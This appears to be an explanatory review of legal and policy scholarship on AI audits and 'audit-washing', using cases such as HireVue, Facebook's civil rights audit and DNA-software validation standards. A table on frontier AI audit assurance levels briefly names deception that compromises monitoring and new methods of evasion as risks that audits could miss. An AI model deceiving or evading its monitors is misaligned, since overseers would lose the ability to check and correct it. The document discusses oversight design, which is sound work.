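# The audit-washing critique: legal scholars on whether AI audits can bind

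## What an AI audit is and what audit-washing means

An AI audit, also called an algorithmic audit, is an examination of an AI system, or of the organisation running it, against stated expectations. The system may rank job applicants, order posts on a social media platform or match a face to a police photograph. The expectations may come from a statute, a technical standard or the vendor's own promises. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, also require that the examiners work separately from the engineers who built the system, and that the examination serve accountability, so that its results bear on some decision about the system. On this definition, even a careful fairness study of a hypothetical model is not an audit, because it has no real target.

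Audit-washing is the use of an inadequate audit to claim credit for meeting laws or norms without doing the work. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, and Julia Tréhu, a fellow at the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, focused on this charge in a paper that went through three versions. They posted a draft, *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (Goodman and Tréhu, 2022), on the research repository SSRN in September 2022. The German Marshall Fund published its own version, *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, that November. The Santa Clara High Technology Law Journal published the last version, retitled *Algorithmic Auditing* (Goodman and Tréhu, 2023). Goodman also served as senior adviser for algorithmic justice at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department.

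Lawmakers turned to audits because they could not see how the systems they wanted to regulate worked. A model trained on old loan records learns to sort borrowers into good and bad risks, but publishing its code would not show an outsider how it does so. Computer scientists have tried to build models whose decisions can be explained, but Goodman and Tréhu judged in 2022 that nobody could yet rely on those explanations to hold a system to account. An auditor instead investigates the system directly and reports, for example, whether it is accurate or whether it discriminates. The public can use those findings without understanding the model.

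Audits also appealed for their speed. At a panel that Goodman moderated in June 2022, the congressional adviser Anna Lenhart praised them as a way to oversee an industry that changes faster than Congress can write statutes (transcript in Hendrix 2022, *The Sunday Show*). But Goodman called the turn to audits almost a desperate "Hail Mary" by people who did not know how to regulate these systems, or did not want to. By then the European Union had agreed on the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to have yearly outside audits, and New York City had passed a law requiring bias audits of hiring tools.

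### Kinds of audit

People use the word "audit" for reviews of very different rigour. Goodman and Tréhu use it for a review that measures a firm against standards set by others, and they call a review against the firm's own goals an assessment. Their example is the outside privacy assessment that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, often requires when it settles a case against a firm. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, but during the same period several courts ruled against the company, in some cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

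An impact assessment is a study of a system's likely effects, usually done before anyone builds or deploys it. Canada's version is a questionnaire that federal agencies must complete when they begin designing a system and again before it goes into production. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe impact assessments as more open-ended than audits because they cover the trade-offs behind a decision to release a system as well as its measured performance. Legislators do not distinguish between the two terms. A bill introduced in Washington, DC, in 2021 called its yearly impact assessments audits, and the draft EU AI Act required "conformity assessments" that Goodman and Tréhu regard as internal audits.

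*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) also classifies audits by the auditor's contractual relationship to the company. A company's own staff carry out first-party audits. Amazon, for example, abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, though the public seldom learns what such reviews find. Contractors carry out second-party audits, as the consultancy ORCAA did for HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates. Third-party auditors have no contract with the company they audit. ProPublica's journalists, for example, showed that a score for predicting reoffending falsely flagged Black defendants at higher rates than white ones. Without a contract, third-party auditors usually struggle to get data, and the company may retaliate when they publish their results.

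Writers disagree on how to apply these labels. Goodman and Tréhu describe the audits under the Digital Services Act as third-party. AlgorithmWatch (2023), a European advocacy group, calls them second-party because the platforms contract and pay the auditors, and Birhane and colleagues class the same auditors as internal. Goodman and Tréhu also cite a human rights assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar as a case of a firm auditing itself without clear standards, while Raji and colleagues list it as a third-party audit because Facebook engaged a non-profit organisation to do it. The choice of label can also matter commercially. The hiring software company pymetrics marketed a study of its product as a "third-party audit" although it had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors, and researchers protested in an open letter.

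### The four questions

To address this confusion, Goodman and Tréhu ask that every audit scheme specify who conducts the audit, what it examines, and when, why, and how it is done. They expect the answers to vary, since a system that sorts faces for law enforcement needs a different audit from one that counts empty desks. For a tool that ranks job applicants, for example, much depends on each answer.

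A vendor can use its own analysts or hire an outside firm to audit its AI system. Its own analysts have full access and can fix faults before launch, but nobody outside can verify their favourable report. An outside firm's report should be more credible, provided the firm is independent, sees the data it needs and may publish what it finds. Goodman and Tréhu note that anyone who wanted to read the HireVue audit had to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

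An auditor can examine only the ranking code or the whole hiring process, including what managers told the developers to look for and how often recruiters overrule the ranking. When the audit takes place also matters, because a tool can pass a laboratory test before launch and still perform badly with real applicants.

An audit might check whether a tool complies with discrimination law, or assure buyers that it predicts job performance as well as its vendor says. A tool could pass one of these audits and fail the other, so a buyer learns very little from the claim that it "passed an audit" alone.

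Goodman and Tréhu separate two senses of "how" an audit is done. The first is the technique, which can mean inspecting code and data, comparing inputs with outputs, or reviewing the firm's procedures. The second is the audit standard, which is used to judge the findings. An auditor who has measured the gap between the selection rates of men and women still needs a rule for how large a gap is too large. If no outside body has supplied one, the auditor or the client will set one.

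### What counts as audit-washing

Goodman and Tréhu's definition of audit-washing requires both an inadequate audit and a firm that points to it as proof of compliance. The audit may be inadequate because, for example, its standards are unclear or the auditor is not independent of the firm. Citing it gives outsiders false assurance, the mistaken belief that the system or the firm meets a standard.

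The definition does not require an intention to deceive. A poor audit misleads the public just as effectively when the firm sincerely believes it. The later paper *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) emphasizes motive, describing powerful interests that use audits to create an impression of accountability. Jin, Asemota and colleagues focus on effect in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), where audit washing occurs when an audit lends credibility to an inadequate system. The second reading is closer to Goodman and Tréhu's and easier to apply, since motives are hard to prove.

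Goodman and Tréhu describe audit-washing as related to greenwashing and ethics washing, in which a firm takes cosmetic steps to gain a reputation for sustainability or ethics. A company can greenwash with an advertisement, or ethics-wash with a list of principles that its engineers never read. Audit-washing requires some kind of examination, and the firm exploits people's trust in examiners. The closest parallel is in the clothing trade, where SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, uses the term "social washing" for brands' use of audits and certificates to give a misleading impression of responsible production.

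An honest audit can also miss something important. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested commercial face recognition systems for years without measuring differences in performance between demographic groups. After outside researchers published an audit of such differences in 2018, the institute measured them and found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Raji and colleagues treat the original omission as an audit failure, but it becomes audit-washing only if a vendor cites the earlier tests as evidence that its product is fair.

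A firm can also misuse a sound method. Clearview AI, a face recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy across all demographic groups under a test method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. At the time, the company was facing legal action over how it had collected its face data, and accuracy tests could not have settled that complaint. Whether an audit is adequate therefore depends partly on what the firm claims the audit proves.

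### Two harms

Goodman and Tréhu write that a bad audit is "at best meaningless" and at worst excuses the harms it was supposed to reduce. A meaningless audit costs money, and nobody learns anything from it. The more serious risk is what they call a "permission structure", in which people who would otherwise have hesitated over a system go ahead because somebody has audited it. For example, an employer buys the tool, or an official drops an inquiry. On this account, the public may be worse off than with no audit at all.

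Courts offer an unusually clear example of such permission. US forensic laboratories use software to estimate how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. Before using it, they must run a validation study, which Jin and colleagues treat as an audit. In one criminal case, the judge counted the software's compliance with published standards in favour of admitting its results. Yet Jin and colleagues examined five validation reports and found that all five could pass as compliant with one such standard while falling short of its goals. This shows that compliance was weaker evidence of reliability than a court might suppose, though not that the software was wrong in that case.

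Even a competent audit can lend respectability to a product that perhaps should not exist. Goodman and Tréhu relay a criticism of hiring tools that claim to infer a candidate's abilities on pseudo-scientific grounds. An auditor who checks only whether such a tool treats groups equally has accepted the claim that it can infer ability.

### The argument, step by step

Goodman and Tréhu do not lay out their case as a formal argument. The following is a reconstruction:

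1. "AI audit" has no settled meaning, so the word alone does not fix the auditor, the scope, the purpose or the standard.
2. Outsiders nevertheless read "audited" as assurance that the system meets some standard.
3. A firm that is free to settle these matters for itself can therefore choose an audit that costs it little.
4. Where no standard exposes a weak audit and no consequence follows from a bad result, the firm gains the credit and need change nothing.

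An audit without standards and consequences therefore cannot be relied on to make a firm accountable, and may shield it. Firms are able to use audits this way and have reason to, but Goodman and Tréhu describe too few cases to estimate how many do.

The disagreements over labels bear out the first premise. The second is easier to challenge, because people who knew that the word had no fixed meaning ought to discount it. Some do, including the researchers who protested against the pymetrics study. But Bloch-Wehba, Fernandez and Morar observe that an audit conveys formality and rigour, which earn it credibility with companies and the public, and in the DNA case a judge gave weight to compliance. The second premise probably holds for people who must rely on a report without the time or expertise to scrutinise it, and they are most of the people an audit is meant to reassure.

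Premises 1 and 3 depend on whether anyone sets the standards and secures the auditor's independence, which the next section covers. Premise 4 also depends on whether a bad result has consequences, which the section after that covers. Legal mandates then test all three premises together, because a statute can in principle define the audit, restrict the firm's choices and punish a bad result.

### What Goodman and Tréhu do not claim

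Goodman and Tréhu nonetheless call the growth of audits and of laws requiring them "welcome developments". They think algorithmic audits could change the technology business as financial audits changed business in the last century, though in the SSRN draft they call it "fanciful at this stage" to expect AI audits to work as well already. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, goes much further, warning that audits risk entrenching the industry's power and drawing attention away from structural remedies. Goodman and Tréhu concede that audits have drawbacks, including the danger that firms will do no more than the audited standard requires, but they believe the benefits may well outweigh them.

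The critics write mainly about a risk that inadequate audits will mask problematic or illegal practices, and they don't say that most audits are a sham. Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by 'audit-washing' practices* described this as already happening, reporting that such audits "are being used" this way.

The worry predates Goodman and Tréhu's paper. In discussing HireVue, *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) warned that audits without standards are easily used for ethics washing. In August 2021, Jaursch's *Why The EU Needs To Get Audits For Tech Companies Right* asked European lawmakers for clear rules on the content of audits, standards for auditors and consequences for the companies. Goodman and Tréhu cite Jaursch when they write that a bad audit can deflect attention from harm.

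## Standards and auditors: what must be fixed before an audit means anything

Goodman and Tréhu argue that a firm free to choose its auditor and the standard it is audited against can choose an audit that puts little burden on it. Two of their cases show that a firm can have one of these freedoms without the other. Google had an outside assessor but kept its own standard, while HireVue was audited against an outside standard but controlled what the auditor examined.

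### Google and HireVue

The legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle studied the Federal Trade Commission's privacy assessments in 2016 and, according to Goodman and Tréhu, concluded that success in them bore little relation to good privacy practice. For example, Google's assessment suggested perfect compliance, while some court rulings pointed to breaches of wiretapping law. An assessor who checks a company against its own goals can truthfully report that it followed its privacy programme, even if the programme does not address wiretapping law.

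HireVue could not set its own standard in the same way, because discrimination law already covers hiring. It marketed its product as having passed a civil rights audit by the consultancy ORCAA. Farley and Lansang (2025) report in *AI Auditing: First Steps Towards the Effective Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems* that ORCAA found HireVue met a legal standard for nondiscrimination. But Raji and colleagues note that ORCAA had reviewed only the documentation for one of HireVue's candidate assessments and had not independently evaluated its data or models. HireVue controlled the audit's scope and released the results through its own public relations channels. When critics called the audit misleadingly narrow, a nondisclosure agreement kept ORCAA from answering them.

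Firms can also avoid an awkward result by not hiring an auditor. ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, has said that she most often loses work because a client's lawyers fear she will find a problem the client cannot fix, and that the client will then lose its "plausible deniability". If that is common, the firms that commission voluntary audits are disproportionately those that expect to pass.

### Two cases where others fixed more

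Goodman and Tréhu think self-audit might be sufficient in some cases, such as under the Stop Discrimination by Algorithms bill, where civil rights law already makes the standard clear. The attorney general of Washington, DC, proposed the bill in 2021 to cover decisions about credit, jobs, housing and other important opportunities. It would require businesses to audit their own systems every year for disparate impact, which means worse outcomes for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended them. Businesses would also have to consult qualified third parties, keep the records behind each decision for five years, plan how to reduce the risks they find and report to the attorney general.

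However, the bill leaves the method of the audit entirely to the business. Goodman and Tréhu observe, in discussing a federal bill, that scholars have many ways of measuring how differently a system treats different groups. A business could therefore accept the legal prohibition and still choose the measure that makes its system look best. Because the reports do not go to the public, at least at first, the attorney general's staff would have to catch this by scrutinising the method. The independent expert would then be needed in the attorney general's office rather than in the audit.

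The Netherlands Court of Audit fixed more in advance, publishing a framework in 2021 that covers governance, data and models, privacy, IT controls and ethics. It then picked nine algorithms that government agencies were using, favouring those with the greatest effect on citizens and the highest risk of misuse. At least two auditors examined each algorithm through documents, interviews and observation. The agency could supply further evidence before a reassessment, and the whole audit team made the final judgement. In 2022 the Court reported that three of the nine met its requirements. The problems it found included insecure IT and the risks of outsourcing algorithms to suppliers.

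The agencies had neither written the test nor chosen which systems to submit, and most of them failed. This fits Goodman and Tréhu's argument, but the Court deliberately chose risky systems, so its figure is not an estimate of how many government algorithms would fail. The Court was also working after a scandal in which a fraud-detection algorithm had wrongly penalised thousands of families. Goodman and Tréhu doubt that the method would transfer easily to private companies, which might give an auditor less access. They also find the Court's methods too unclear to compare its results with those of other audits.

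### A standard that a poor audit can meet

A published standard can itself let poor audits through, as shown by the DNA software reports that Jin and colleagues examined. A board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published the standard, ASB 018, in 2020 under national rules that require openness, balance and consensus, so vendors did not simply write it for themselves.

The five reports came from laboratories in New York City (two reports), Colorado, Florida and Maryland. All five concerned STRmix, one of the two leading programs. The researchers listed everything that the standard says a laboratory "shall" do and read any ambiguous wording as permissively as possible. For example, laboratories must evaluate whether their test samples suit the software's intended use. A report met this requirement if it contained any claim that the samples were suitable. On this reading, all five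 reports complied.

The researchers then compared the reports with the goals of the standard. One goal is to test the software together with the analyst, who must estimate how many people contributed to a sample before the software can run. Two laboratories gave the software the true number instead. In one of the New York audits, which did use analysts' estimates, the analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples. The laboratory asserted in the same report that a trained analyst would notice certain wrong results and rerun the software, but it had not tested whether analysts do. Another goal is to establish the kinds of sample for which the software is not reliable enough, and none of the five audits set such limits.

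The independence of the laboratory's audit was also in doubt. According to a memo in the Colorado report, the developer of STRmix had submitted the summary and data files for the audit.

Jin and colleagues trace these gaps to undefined terms and to verbs such as "address" and "consider", which a laboratory can satisfy with little or no testing. The standard also lists the parts of an audit separately, so a laboratory can discuss the analyst's input and measure the software's performance without testing the two together.

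The study has limits. Only the Maryland report claims to comply with ASB 018, and three of the others predate it. The researchers estimate that about 100 such reports exist, and an accreditation body might read the requirements more strictly than they did. Two of the researchers also frequently testify as expert witnesses about this kind of evidence. The study therefore shows what the standard permits, but not how often laboratories take advantage of it. Even so, it qualifies Goodman and Tréhu's call for clear and preferably common standards, because a common standard prevents audit-washing only if a poor audit can fail it. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do what and the minimum testing required, and that people outside the laboratories help write them.

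### How financial auditing acquired its rules

Goodman and Tréhu's model for a trustworthy audit is the audit of company accounts, which took about 150 years to reach its present form. England first required such audits in the mid-19th century to protect shareholders from company directors. The early auditors had no uniform rules, no required training and no organised profession. US accountants began to organise around 1900, but independent audits became standard in the financial markets only after the crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 together required public companies to have their financial statements audited.

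An auditor also needs rules to check those statements against. US law lets the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, set accounting standards or recognise those of an independent organisation. The Commission recognises the standards of the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a non-profit body with seven members. Companies follow these standards when preparing their accounts, and auditors follow separate auditing standards when examining them.

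Neither set of rules prevented the Enron scandal. The energy company paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting as well as auditing. Many observers think that these fees, and Andersen's fear of losing the client, contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee auditors. The board registers accounting firms, inspects samples of their work and investigates them. It publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality control if the firm does not fix the problems within 12 months.

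Regulators and third parties, such as investors, can also take legal action against an auditor who fails to identify misstatements or knowingly aids a fraud. This liability depends on standards, because a court needs some measure of what a competent auditor would have done. Goodman and Tréhu warn that without clear standards and goals, AI auditors might be so afraid of liability that their services become useless.

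Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors of the most advanced AI systems are usually much smaller than the companies they examine. These auditors might refuse to audit the riskiest systems if they could be liable for enormous losses. The paper proposes legal protection for auditors who follow established best practices, as long as this does not leave both the developer and the auditor free of liability for the same harm.

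### What carries over to AI

Farley and Lansang want the US government to require audits of at least some AI systems, and an oversight body modelled on the accounting board to certify the auditors and review their work. They predict a "virtuous cycle" in which oversight makes audits more credible, the public learns what a successful audit means, and companies seek more audits. They also suggest temporarily suspending a company's liability after a failed audit so that it will disclose problems and fix them, although people harmed by the system might then have to wait for redress. Because US courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own powers, Congress would have to define the new body's powers carefully. The evidence for the virtuous cycle comes mainly from finance, and Farley and Lansang note that New York City's law on hiring tools includes no significant oversight of auditors.

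Raji and colleagues draw on a wider range of industries, and their evidence on who pays the auditor supports Goodman and Tréhu's concern about independence most strongly. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them than when the audited firm did. Car owners who can choose their own inspectors favour lenient ones. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before. Raji and colleagues conclude that a regulator or accreditation body should choose AI auditors, or that a central fund should pay them. They are less sure about forcing companies to change auditors regularly, because each new auditor has to learn the company's systems.

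This evidence also shows a weakness in the financial auditing model, in which companies still pay their auditors. Raji and colleagues cite research that found similar problems in accounting. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, the German payments company, as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying AI auditors.

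The analogy with financial auditing is weaker still for standards. Accountants have recognised principles for reporting a company's profits, but experts disagree about how to measure fairness, and a fairer system may be less accurate or less private. An oversight board can discipline an auditor who ignores a standard, but it cannot make experts agree on one. Raji and colleagues suggest starting from existing law, though this works only where a law already addresses the harm. For instance, an auditor would ask whether an advertising platform violates a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act, not whether it is biased.

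AI auditors also lack the access that auditors in other fields have. Every audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed gives auditors some confidential information. They consider the lack of such access the most serious weakness in AI auditing, and they reject trade secrecy as an excuse. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, tests face recognition models through an interface that keeps the models private.

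### Objections to fixing standards

Goodman and Tréhu concede that a standard can become a ceiling and may soon be out of date. Evidence from accounting is mixed. Raji and colleagues cite a Belgian study in which a move towards more rule-based auditing reduced errors and made auditors more independent, but they also cite research suggesting that overly detailed standards encourage box-ticking. Brundage and colleagues recommend durable goals with flexible methods. Yet the DNA standard had ambitious goals and flexible requirements, and poor audits could still comply. A workable compromise would be to fix the minimum tests that every auditor must perform and let them add others.

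The cost of audits is also a heavier burden for small firms and new entrants. Raji and colleagues cite an estimate that public companies spend an average of $2.2 million each to comply with the financial reporting requirements of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Goodman and Tréhu expect requirements to vary with risk, which would spare many small firms the most demanding audits. A precise standard may also save money, since an auditor answering a narrow legal question has less to investigate than one judging whether a system is ethical. But a small firm with a high-risk product would still have to pay a substantial amount.

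Another objection is that auditing a tool implies that using it is acceptable. Farley and Lansang present audits as an alternative to banning AI systems, because a ban imposed with imperfect information could rule out beneficial uses. This answer is reasonable for a tool that works but has faults, though less convincing for a hiring tool that cannot measure what it claims to. Raji and colleagues note that critics have accused HireVue of focusing on fairness at the expense of harder questions, such as whether its product is valid. A standard could require auditors to test validity first, so that a tool that failed would get no credit for treating groups equally. Some tools may work as advertised and still be objectionable, and lawmakers have to decide whether to allow those.

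AI may change too quickly for any standard to keep up. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because a developer may change a model's instructions, safety filters or access to other software. They propose that each audit report state the conditions its conclusions depend on, and that certification lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, examine major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor the system's behaviour automatically.

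The paper also proposes four levels of assurance so that readers can tell how much an audit has established. The costs are rough estimates for companies that develop the most advanced AI systems.

| Level | Duration | Access | Estimated cost | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to the audited system and some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
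| 2: moderate | Months | Partial access to the workings of key systems, safety records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training of other models; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | Full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Full access, tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

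These levels address the ambiguity that makes audit-washing possible, but only if companies and the press report them. At level 1, the auditor largely trusts the company's statements, and a customer told only that the system "passed an audit" will not know this. Financial auditors have long had a similar problem, because the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees there was no fraud.

Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could benefit from greater demand for audits. They nevertheless openly acknowledge that the field has far to go. In January 2026 they judged that only a few very recent assessments had reached level 1, and they described level 3 as at least very difficult and level 4 as infeasible.

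## Consequences: whether an audit changes what a firm does

Goodman and Tréhu's main example of an audit without consequences is an audit of Facebook, now Meta, by auditors who were willing to criticise their client publicly.

### The Facebook civil rights audit

In May 2018 Facebook hired Laura Murphy, a former American Civil Liberties Union executive, to assess its record on civil rights (Ortutay, *Facebook civil rights audit finds 'serious setbacks' marred progress*, 2020). Civil rights groups and some members of Congress had pressed for the audit, which the groups saw as a less adversarial way to change the company. Murphy and a team from the law firm Relman Colfax, led by Megan Cacace, consulted more than 100 organisations and published three reports, the last in July 2020. That report, *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2020), recalled that the company had not at first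 committed to publishing anything. Top managers also took little part until advocates applied pressure and Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, took charge.

The Facebook audit covered only the United States and the company's main app. The auditors also acted as advisers, pressing the company to change policies they were still examining. Both auditors agreed to keep consulting for Facebook afterwards, and Relman Colfax was helping to develop its staff training. Enron's auditor similarly combined auditing and advising, though Facebook's auditors did not hold back their criticism.

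Murphy and Cacace credited Facebook with a broader policy against voter suppression, a new policy against interference with the 2020 census, and a commitment to hire a vice president for civil rights. But they found its overall approach "too reactive and piecemeal". In September 2019 the company said it would continue to exempt politicians from fact-checking. In May 2020 it left up three posts by President Trump that they believed clearly broke its rules, two by encouraging voter suppression and one by spreading hateful or violent speech. The auditors warned that such decisions left the coming election open to interference.

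Goodman and Tréhu say the Facebook audit is not explicitly about algorithms, but it has a chapter on algorithmic bias. Facebook had built a tool called Fairness Flow, which looks for gaps in a model's training data and compares the model's accuracy across groups. Its use was voluntary, and some teams did not have access to it. The company was also piloting a process for teams to consult in-house experts on fairness. The auditors, Murphy and Cacace, could not judge whether these pilots worked, because the pilots were new and they had not seen the full details. They recommended that Facebook test its existing models regularly and make guidance and training on bias mandatory for every team building models.

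### What Facebook did with the findings

Sandberg replied the day the final report came out, writing in *Making Progress on Civil Rights* (Sandberg, 2020) that Facebook would adopt more of the auditors' proposals but "won't make every change they call for". Rashad Robinson, president of the civil rights group Color of Change, said the recommendations were "a road map without a vehicle" unless Facebook acted. The journalist Casey Newton doubted that even full adoption would change much, since one person would still make the final decision on what 1.73 billion daily users could post.

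In the German Marshall Fund version of their paper, Goodman and Tréhu accept that Facebook's auditors were independent and critical. But they treat the case as a warning, because only the identity of the auditors was clear. The auditors followed no standard set in advance, so outsiders could not easily compare the results with another company's audit. No benchmark defined failure, and nobody could make Facebook act on the findings. They think damage to Facebook's reputation was not enough to force the reforms it needed.

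They also ask whether an audit can be a success if its most concrete outcome is a vague promise to consider a new policy. This undersells the audit, since Facebook had changed several policies while it was under way. The case is evidence that a firm can receive a critical audit and still decide for itself which findings to act on. It isn't a clear example of audit-washing, because although Sandberg quoted Murphy's praise for the company's improvements, the headlines were damning.

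Meta (2021) counted 117 recommendations and actions from the audit. By November 2021 it had implemented 65, classed 42 as in progress or ongoing, and declined two, and it was still evaluating eight. In March 2023 Roy Austin, the vice president hired after the audit, reported in *An Update on Meta's Civil Rights Progress* that 97 were implemented or ongoing, 11 were in progress, three were under evaluation and six had been declined. The figures are not directly comparable, because Austin grouped ongoing work with finished work, while the 2021 report grouped it with work in progress.

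The totals also make the company look more compliant than it was. The 117 items include things Facebook had already done, such as removing posts that broke its voting rules. The 2021 list classed mandatory civil rights screening of all products as "in progress or ongoing", although, according to a footnote, Meta had not decided whether to make it mandatory. Both items Meta had declined by then concerned elections, the civil rights groups' greatest worry. One would have sent users' reports of voter interference to human reviewers, and the other would have let users appeal when a reviewer found no violation. Sixteen months after the audit, Meta was still evaluating the proposals for mandatory bias testing and training, and Austin's totals do not show what became of them.

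In *Meta Takes Steps on Civil Rights, More Work Is Needed* (2021), the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, commended Meta for examining itself but called for more substantial work. A company can drop voluntary commitments without an auditor's approval, and Meta later dropped some of its own. Axios (2025) reported that Austin was leaving in the same week that Meta closed a fact-checking operation, loosened its restrictions on hate speech and ended diversity programmes.

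Advertising went differently because Facebook faced legal claims. In March 2019 it settled lawsuits by the National Fair Housing Alliance, the American Civil Liberties Union and others, and agreed to stop advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting people by age, gender or ZIP code. It had the new system in place by December. But Facebook's algorithms still chose which people in the target audience saw each advertisement, and a study by Northeastern University and the non-profit group Upturn suggested the results could still be biased. Facebook consulted experts about the problem, but Murphy and Cacace complained that this did not match the urgency civil rights groups felt.

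In March 2019 the federal Department of Housing and Urban Development charged that the way Facebook determined who saw advertisements broke fair housing law. The charge was still pending when the audit ended. In June 2022 the company settled a federal housing discrimination case and agreed to build a system to distribute housing advertisements more evenly. The Justice Department later agreed numerical targets with Meta and announced that a court would oversee compliance until June 2026. Guidehouse, a consultancy Meta had proposed, checked Meta's compliance reports against these targets. This reviewer was not ideally independent either, but it had a fixed standard to apply, and a court oversaw the agreement.

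The comparison is imperfect because the government had a strong legal basis for acting on housing and might have had none for acting on the Trump posts. Still, the same company accepted outside checks on an algorithm under legal pressure while it left internal bias testing voluntary. More recently, according to the consultancy Protiviti (2026), Meta agreed in a settlement to new age checks, usage limits and parental controls. An independent auditor must evaluate how Meta implements these measures and publish summaries of the findings.

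### How a weak audit can help a firm legally

An audit that changes nothing inside a firm may still help the firm with judges and regulators. The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how this can happen in *Working Law* (2016), a study of US employment discrimination law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not spell out how employers should comply. Employers responded by setting up equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers promoted as legal requirements. Judges first mentioned these structures in their rulings, then treated them as relevant evidence, and eventually accepted them as signs of fair treatment without asking whether they worked.

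Edelman calls this symbolic compliance. The organisations that a law is meant to control end up shaping what it means. Edelman accepts that a symbolic structure, such as a grievance procedure, can also be effective. The problem arises when courts stop checking whether it is. Edelman and colleagues examined federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges deferred to such structures more often over time.

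The legal scholar Ari Waldman applied this account to privacy law in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) and *Industry Unbound* (2021), drawing on interviews with people in the technology industry. Privacy rules often use broad terms such as "reasonable" security. Companies respond with privacy officers, training, impact assessments and audits, and the staff who run these programmes largely decide what compliance means in practice. The Federal Trade Commission's privacy assessments fit this pattern because the companies wrote the goals that the assessors checked. Judges have had fewer chances to defer in this field because the Commission settles most of its privacy cases.

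Evidence from AI audits supports the early steps of Edelman's account. The law often leaves the content of an audit open, and HireVue used a narrow audit in its marketing. The claim that courts and regulators will come to accept weak audits as proof of compliance is mostly an inference from employment and privacy law. In the nearest AI example, a judge counted DNA software's compliance with published standards in its favour, but the judge was deciding whether to admit evidence, not whether a company had broken the law. The Facebook case counts against the claim, since the audit did not stop the government from suing.

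Legislators could write laws that let weak audits protect firms from liability. Goodman and Tréhu note that an audit can be a precondition for immunity. Under such a law, a firm with a poor audit would not have to wait for judges to start deferring to audits.

### Critics who want more than audits

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2023 that audits were among several "AI half-measures". In his *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (Hartzog 2023), he called them necessary but insufficient. On their own, they might persuade lawmakers that they had done enough and the public that new systems were little cause for worry. He argued that a checklist was "no match for the staggering fortune" to be made from exploiting people's data and labour and, citing Waldman, that industry had turned similar checks in privacy law into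 a box-ticking exercise.

Hartzog had two further objections to relying on bias audits. Choosing a definition of fairness is a political decision, so legislators should make it rather than leave it to companies. And a system that works equally well for every group can still help its owner manipulate or dominate people, and greater accuracy may make it more attractive for that purpose. Hartzog asked Congress to impose duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality on companies, to hold developers responsible for their design choices, and to ban the most dangerous uses.

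Some of these remedies would resist symbolic compliance better than others. A duty of care is at least as open to interpretation as the ban on employment discrimination, and a company could respond by adding another policy and another office. A ban on a particular use leaves less room for this. Under either remedy, someone has to find out what the company is doing, so Hartzog's argument that audits are not a complete answer is more convincing than a rejection of audits altogether would be.

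The AI Now Institute comes closer to that position. It fears that large technology companies will shape how audits work, and that audits will draw attention away from structural remedies such as breaking up concentrated markets or prohibiting harmful systems. The Facebook audit partly supports this concern, since none of its 117 items would have made the company smaller or stopped it from profiling users for advertisers. But the audit did not prevent other action. While it was running, civil rights groups settled their lawsuits, the housing department brought its charge and campaigners organised an advertising boycott.

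### The case for voluntary audits

Jakob Mökander, Luciano Floridi and colleagues defend "ethics-based auditing", which examines an organisation's conduct against ethical principles that may go beyond the law. They present it as a complement to regulation, but believe it can improve conduct without legal sanctions. A regular audit makes a firm state what its systems are for, record its decisions and assign responsibility for them, so the firm may notice harms earlier. When Mökander and Floridi studied such an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca, they found that the firm struggled to agree on common standards across its units and to measure outcomes. It is easier for such a study to show that an audit changed a firm's procedures than that it benefited people outside the firm.

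The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sympathetic to the technology industry, also prefers voluntary frameworks. One reason to agree is that firms can revise a voluntary framework as methods improve, whereas a statute may lock in an immature method. Staff may also be more candid in voluntary audits if they do not fear that their findings will end up in court.

Facebook's experience gives this view some support, since it shows that an audit can change some of what a firm does even without legal consequences. The company widened its voter suppression policy at the auditors' urging. It also promised to put job and credit ads in a public ad library, which its legal settlement did not require. By March 2023, more than 50,000 employees had taken civil rights training.

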